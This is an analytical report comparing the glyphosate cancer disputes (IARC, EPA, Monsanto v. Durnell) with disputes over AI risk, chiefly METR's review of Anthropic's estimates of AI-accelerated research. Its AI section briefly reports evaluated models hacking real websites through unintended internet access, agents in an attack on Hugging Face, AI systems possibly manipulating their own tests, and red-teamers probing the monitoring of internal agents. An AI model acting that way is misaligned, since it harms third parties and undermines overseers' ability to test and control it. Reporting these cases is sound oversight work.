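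Curl's summary goes too far, because "sufficient" and "probable" are grades and the team deliberately gave none. The Washington Post story also goes too far in saying that glyphosate causes tumours in animals, since the review concludes only that it is associated with them. The Center for Biological Diversity claims that no independent scientists ever review the EPA's cancer findings, which is wrong for glyphosate because the advisory panel reviewed those findings in 2016. It would be fairer to complain that the EPA mostly ignored the panel's advice.

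Meyerowitz-Katz is right that there are no new data, and he quotes the hedges that the campaigners leave out. But "may be a human carcinogen" contradicts the EPA's verdict, which requires no basis for concern, and the reviewers plainly saw one. He also calls the top dose in the Ramazzini Institute's rat study, 50 milligrams per kilogram a day, extremely high. He is comparing it with the exposure of someone eating treated food, and by that standard it is high, but it is only about seven times the EPA's highest estimate for an unprotected worker.

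Taken literally, the team's wording on the human evidence, with its reservation about chance, comes very close to IARC's definition of limited evidence. Whether IARC's rules would then lead to Group 2A or 2B could depend on the grade for the animal evidence. By dropping the grades, the team left out the one piece of information that would have shown whether it agreed with IARC or stood somewhere between IARC and the EPA. The phrase "may be" weakly suggests an intermediate position.

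In the same year, the University of Washington's *Seattle Statement on Glyphosate and Public Health* asserted that glyphosate and its products "can cause cancer", with the strongest human evidence for NHL. It drew on much the same studies of farmers as the federal team, so its stronger wording reflects a different judgement of those studies.

### The EPA's unfinished assessment

The EPA is now redoing the work that the Ninth Circuit rejected. Its administrator, Lee Zeldin, confirmed in the summer that staff were preparing a draft risk assessment, which was on track for the end of the year, according to McKinnon (2026), in *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review*. In August the EPA invited comment on its search of the published literature. The law had originally required the EPA to finish the whole review by October 2022.

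In September the EPA and the health department said they would work together to "expand the evidence" for the review. They have signed a memorandum of understanding and set up a technical working group to share research and look for gaps. A public comment period on the review was due to close in late November, days after the three preprints appeared (Gillam, 2026, *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*).

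The new assessment is to cover genetic damage and effects on reproduction and development as well as cancer. It will consider exposure through food, commercial products and work, with special attention to infants and children. The EPA will still make the decision, and a spokesman told the Washington Post that the agency would evaluate the federal reviews "the same way we evaluate every study". That is a sensible policy if the agency follows its guidelines this time. But a systematic review assesses existing studies, and the EPA already has nearly all the research behind these ones. The reviews could add a different judgement from inside the same government, and the EPA will have to explain why it accepts or rejects that judgement.

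### What the two verdicts did in law

In July 2017, IARC's classification led California to add glyphosate to its list of chemicals that cause cancer. A state law, Proposition 65, requires California to list chemicals that IARC has identified as carcinogens, without judging the evidence again. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical.

The state also exempted glyphosate exposures below 1.1 milligrams a day from the warning, a level calculated to keep the lifetime risk of cancer below 1 in 100,000. That is more than five times the cautious European estimate of how much glyphosate an adult eats in a day, so even a state that had adopted IARC's verdict did not expect ordinary food to need a warning.

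Growers and manufacturers sued, and in 2018 a federal judge blocked California's warning before it took effect, reasoning that it would mislead people to say glyphosate was known to cause cancer when most regulators, including the EPA, had found otherwise. In August 2019 the EPA told companies that it would treat the warning on a glyphosate label as false and misleading. The Ninth Circuit upheld the block in November 2023, within 17 months of its own ruling that the EPA could not justify "not likely". The two rulings are compatible because, if the evidence is uncertain, the government may not declare the question settled or force companies to state the opposite conclusion as settled.

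IARC's verdict had more effect on juries. Tens of thousands of people with NHL sued Monsanto after 2015. The company lost the first three trials, with damages in the tens of millions of dollars, but has won a number of cases since. *Ethical Concerns Leads Scientific Journal to Retract Glyphosate Safety Study* (2026), by the shareholder campaign group As You Sow, counts more than 177,000 lawsuits since Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 and mentions one case with damages of $2.1 billion.

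Unlike either agency, a jury has to decide whether Roundup probably caused one person's illness and whether the company did wrong. Its verdict is therefore poor evidence about glyphosate in general. Jurors hear the experts each side has chosen, and another jury that hears similar experts may decide the other way.

John Durnell, who lives in Missouri, sued Monsanto over his cancer. In 2023 a jury awarded him $1.25 million because Roundup's label carried no cancer warning, but it cleared the company of negligence and of selling a defectively designed product, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. The Missouri appeals court upheld the award, and the case went on to reach the Supreme Court.

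Monsanto argued that federal law barred such a claim, because the pesticide statute forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Lower courts had disagreed about whether the EPA's approval of a label counts as a federal requirement. If it does, a jury that holds a company liable for leaving out a warning is in effect imposing a different requirement.

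Seven of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed with Monsanto in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026. "Federal law requires Monsanto to sell Roundup with the label that EPA approved," Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority, as quoted by News From The States. According to the law firm Dechert, he relied on an earlier case in which the Court had treated federal approval of a medical device the same way.

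Durnell's side had a good counter-argument. The statute also prohibits selling a "misbranded" pesticide, and a company cannot defend itself by pointing to its registration alone. They argued that the EPA's approval therefore does not settle whether a label is adequate. The majority answered that this provision applies to enforcement by the EPA, not to state lawsuits. Otherwise, it wrote, as quoted by Greenberg Traurig, companies would face "potentially massive tort liability for doing what EPA required them to do". Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Neil Gorsuch, dissented because she thought Durnell's claim paralleled the federal statute and so added nothing to its requirements.

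Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the Supreme Court ruled as it did because the EPA had registered the product and approved a label without a cancer warning. The Court did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, and its reasoning would apply equally if the EPA were wrong. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit had thrown out the agency's health findings but left the registration in place. Companies can therefore rely on the label even though the EPA has not yet replaced the rejected cancer assessment.

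Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026) describes the Court as shielding the company from liability over Roundup. This is slightly too broad, because the ruling concerns warnings and not, for example, defective design. But according to the High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*, Bayer says the vast majority of claims are about warnings, and it expects courts to dismiss them. The justices soon set aside another Missouri judgment against Monsanto and told the state court to reconsider it. On 20 November a judge approved a $7.25 billion settlement to compensate people with NHL, including some who have yet to bring a claim.

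Anyone who wants a cancer warning on Roundup's label now has to persuade the EPA. Even if the agency changed glyphosate's cancer classification, the label might not get a warning. The EPA classifies two other pesticides, mancozeb and chlorothalonil, as "likely" human carcinogens, yet The New Lede (2026) reports that the only cancer warnings on their labels are the ones California requires.

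## Rival verdicts on the risks of AI

Several bodies now assess the risks of AI from overlapping evidence, and some have begun to disagree in public. The best-documented dispute is about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, judged that a report Anthropic published in August understated the effect. Neither side compared the dispute with glyphosate, so the parallels drawn here are inferences from the two sets of documents.

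### The assessing bodies

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest equivalent to an IARC monograph. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. They review existing research and do not recommend policies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, as IARC's experts do. National bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation run their own tests, and companies sometimes let them try a model before its release.

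| Body | Main question | Evidence | Form of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | What can general-purpose AI do, what are the risks, and how can people manage them? | Existing research | Prose, no overall grade |
| UN scientific panel | What does research show about AI's opportunities, risks and effects? | Existing research | Yearly summary, no policy prescriptions |
| National institutes | How capable and secure are particular models? | Their own tests, some with early access | Test results, no shared scale |
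| METR | Varies, for example how much AI speeds up AI research | Public models and whatever companies agree to share | Estimates with ranges, and reviews of companies' arguments |
| Developers | Has a model crossed the company's own threshold, and how much risk remains? | All their internal data | Threshold met or not, and words such as "low" |

These bodies are less separate than they appear in the table. METR says it works with the AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If all three reached the same conclusion, that might be partly because they relied on the same people.

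Clear disputes between public bodies are hard to find. The two international panels summarize the whole field rather than classify individual models, so a national institute's test result seldom contradicts them directly. Developers do classify their own models, but on different scales. FutureSearch reports that Google DeepMind's document for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists neither of the company's two alert levels for automated AI research as reached. Weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold. Both may be right, because each company wrote its own definition.

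### What Anthropic and METR concluded

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, including a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double their earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. That earlier rate is the fastest Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to the research.

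Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, better methods and more computing power together used to have the same effect each year as a ninefold increase in computing. Because such gains multiply, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in mid-August and covered models up to 15 July, said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* by the commentator Markus Brinsa (2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up factor just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor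 of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The same day, METR published a wider study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Their main measure combined a model's results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, into one score.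 The table shows how the estimates vary.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| The same under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The evaluators also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Most, but not all, of the METR team accepted the overall estimate.

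Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

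Anthropic's position was also changing. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November before its stock market debut, said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. A second amendment, filed on 10 November, said that the company had met it, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said with some uncertainty that the model itself had not met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

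### Why they differed

The August disagreement was largely about how to describe a number close to a cut-off. Access was not the main issue, because METR had seen Anthropic's private report. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would turn a ninefold yearly gain into a 76-fold one (9 to the power 1.97), compared with 81-fold at the threshold of 2. No available measurement could distinguish the two. Treating METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 loosely as a probability distribution gives a 40% to 50% chance that the true rate is above 2.

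A similar problem arose with the kidney tumours in the 1983 mouse study, where the choice of statistical method moved the result across the 5% line for statistical significance. Anyone can recalculate that result from the published tumour counts. Anthropic's readers were worse off in this respect, because the public version of the August report left out the company's own doubt about which side of the line it was on.

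The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of progress without much help from AI. If AI was already helping a lot in 2025, METR's baseline was too fast for this purpose and its estimate is too low. But Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, in which case the estimate is too high.

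The wording "observe or expect" also matters because the November filing relied on expectations. Anthropic could in principle have declared the threshold met in August if it had already expected to double its rate. Neither the public wording of the August report nor the later filing shows when that expectation changed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the public documents that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (Cotra 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

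Differences in access to evidence explain much more of the gap between METR and people outside the company than of the gap over glyphosate, where the studies that only regulators had seen would probably not have changed IARC's verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also argues that the public models alone would suggest one jump followed by ordinary progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

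Outsiders also have to infer the company's overall speed from scraps such as staff surveys. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra thinks this fits METR's estimate of about 2. Researchers find better methods by combining labour with computing for experiments, so if the two matter equally:

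progress in methods = √(labour × computing)

If computing power stays the same, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The agreement with the staff polls is only weak evidence. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that an earlier generation of models multiplied effective labour by only about 1.55.

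METR had already criticized this sort of evidence in May, when its review of Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026) found that a staff survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Such answers can be misleading. In an earlier METR trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

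### Where the comparison with glyphosate holds

Both fields depend on companies for their most important evidence. Manufacturers ran nearly all the rodent studies, and AI developers hold nearly all the data on unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. The AI evidence is weaker in this respect, because pesticide law obliges manufacturers to submit certain studies whatever the results. METR cannot compel disclosure, so Anthropic could decline its requests.

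Incomplete company data can change what an investigator finds. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes an outside investigation of an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part. The major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied fuller data. Similarly, the EPA learned of missing glyphosate studies from other agencies' reviews, but the missing AI evidence seems to have mattered more.

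AI evaluations also have a gap like the one between technical glyphosate and the products farmers spray. A benchmark usually tests a model in a controlled setting, while the deployed system may have tools, passwords and an internet connection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the August report, Mowshowitz writes that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that this led to three incidents in which they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. A test of the models' hacking skill could not have revealed that the barrier meant to keep them offline was faulty.

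Deployment can also make a model safer, because a company can add monitoring and block dangerous requests, whereas surfactants mostly make glyphosate more toxic. An assessor of AI therefore has to test the safeguards as well. A METR staff member and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did this at OpenAI. They spent three weeks looking for ways around the monitoring of internal agents and found several new weaknesses (METR's *Updates*).

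An AI model's capability corresponds roughly to hazard, and the harm it is likely to cause corresponds roughly to risk. The distinction matters more here than it did for EFSA and IARC, which had both judged hazard. METR and Anthropic agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but disagreed about whether the models had reached a warning level for capability. A reader who saw only "METR disputes Anthropic's risk report" could easily have missed that agreement.

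However, "hazard" does not have a settled meaning. The OECD's incident monitor uses it for an event that could lead to harm, which is not what toxicologists mean by it. One entry labels Anthropic's August disclosures a hazard on the grounds that no actual harm or incident had occurred (OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026)). But the entry's summary mentions recent internal cyber incidents, so the label is doubtful even by the monitor's definition.

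Benchmarks, trials with people and incident reports could serve as three streams of evidence. Benchmarks are somewhat like rodent studies: the conditions are controlled, but the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Trials measure the effect on real work, but they are slow and usually small. Incident reports show what has gone wrong in practice, but their number depends on how hard companies look and what they disclose. A rise in reports could therefore mean more dangerous systems, better monitoring or more use.

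### Where it breaks down

Studies of glyphosate accumulate because the molecule has not changed since 1974, but AI models change too quickly for research on them to build up in the same way. Understanding AI reports METR's estimates of the longest programming tasks that successive models could finish, measured by how long a person would need. The figure was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. A study as long as a rat bioassay, begun when GPT-4 was released, would still have been running when o1 was released. The figure then rose from 3 hours in August 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026.

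AI tests also become less useful over time, because a benchmark that the best models have nearly solved can no longer distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Toxicologists can still use the 1983 mouse data, but AI assessors may have to replace their tests every year.

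Few AI experiments are repeated under the same conditions. Reviewers of glyphosate could check whether a tumour found in one mouse study appeared in four others, but METR's study of Anthropic was one team's work at one company over one period. Another team could reanalyse the same records if Anthropic let it, but nobody could interview the staff again as they were in October. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It assessed the danger of AI agents operating inside a company without permission, so it cannot confirm the estimate of research speed.

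AI bodies also have no agreed categories. IARC and the EU share definitions of limited and sufficient evidence, so readers can see where they disagreed. No shared definitions link Anthropic's "low" risk to Google DeepMind's alert levels or to the prose of the international panels. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Another assessor could accept every fact behind that change and still be unable to say whether its own rating would have been "low".

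Unlike a rat in a cancer study, an AI system can also interfere with its own test. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and that they may do much of the analysis that risk assessments depend on. Analysts of the Hugging Face incident used AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and were overconfident.

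Publishing evidence about the risks of AI could increase those risks, a problem with no real parallel in the glyphosate dispute. Releasing a rat study may cost a manufacturer money, but it does not make the herbicide more dangerous. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same, which would add to the danger if fast progress is itself dangerous. Anthropic also has an ordinary commercial interest in secrecy, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular redaction is meant to limit that danger or protect the business.

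The companies' interests also differ. A pesticide manufacturer nearly always wants its product cleared. An AI developer may gain from appearing to advance quickly, especially when it is about to sell shares, but crossing its own safety threshold brings duties. Anthropic's plan at that threshold includes ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work and a risk report that an impartial outsider reviews. A critic therefore cannot assume that the company would prefer either a low or a high estimate.

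### Practices worth borrowing

A shared evidence table would be the most useful. Each row would name a piece of evidence, its date, what it measures, which bodies have seen it and whether it is public. IARC and EFSA could have used one to settle their argument over which rodent studies each had considered. METR has made a start. Its assessment of Anthropic includes a table of important evidence that it was and was not allowed to discuss. For an earlier report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)), so the evaluators could see what the public version left out.

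Such a table could leak secrets even without the data, because METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. The public version would have to use broad descriptions, while a few outside reviewers could see the full one. A national institute would be a natural reviewer, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the unredacted report. But giving more people access increases the risk of theft. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

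Publishing a grade for each evidence stream would show where two bodies disagree. In the Anthropic case, METR might have graded the benchmark evidence moderate and the staff polls weak, and graded the redacted internal records separately. Readers would at least have known how much of the verdict depended on material they could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* already does something related by judging a company's evidence separately from its conclusion. It agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion but found the published support inadequate.

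Grading the evidence would take time, since the bodies would first have to agree on what "moderate" means, and the grades could give a false impression of precision. Grades would not produce agreement by themselves, as the dispute between IARC and the EU over the mouse tumours showed. But anyone could see that the animal studies were the main source of that disagreement, and in most disputes about AI the main source is hard to identify.

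Setting the rules in advance is harder for AI than for pesticides. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it rewrote the threshold for automated research between its February and August reports. It may have had good reasons, since it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. Mowshowitz accepts that rules sometimes need to change, but expects companies to redefine or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. A company that has just seen its results is badly placed to judge whether the old rule was mistaken.

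As a compromise, a new rule could take effect only from the next assessment, with that first verdict published under both the old rule and the new one. This would roughly double part of the work, and it would sometimes oblige a company to announce that it had crossed a threshold it now considered badly chosen. That embarrassment is worth accepting, because readers could see whether a different verdict came from the change in the rule or from a change in the models.

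Stating the exact question takes very little effort. Each verdict should specify whether it concerns one model or a company's whole research programme, present systems or expected ones, and capability or likely harm. It should also include a date after which nobody should rely on it. Anthropic's two statements in November would have confused fewer people if each had included these details. A body could still choose a narrow question to avoid an awkward answer, as critics accused the EPA of doing when it confined its cancer verdict to pure glyphosate. Other bodies would need to be free to say that the question was the wrong one.

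A jointly written account of a disagreement would help most when two bodies have read the same material. METR and Anthropic could write down whether they differ over the data, the baseline or the meaning of "expect", and what result in the next three months would change either side's mind. Such an account could also help colleagues within one organization. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, published his own model of how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers and noted that others at METR disagreed with its assumptions.

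However, a company could use the negotiations to soften or delay criticism. For example, Anthropic had the right to veto another METR review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. A joint account would therefore need a deadline, after which each side could publish its own version without the other's consent. IARC and EFSA had no such deadline in 2016, and their planned meeting collapsed over corrections to a fact sheet and a letter.
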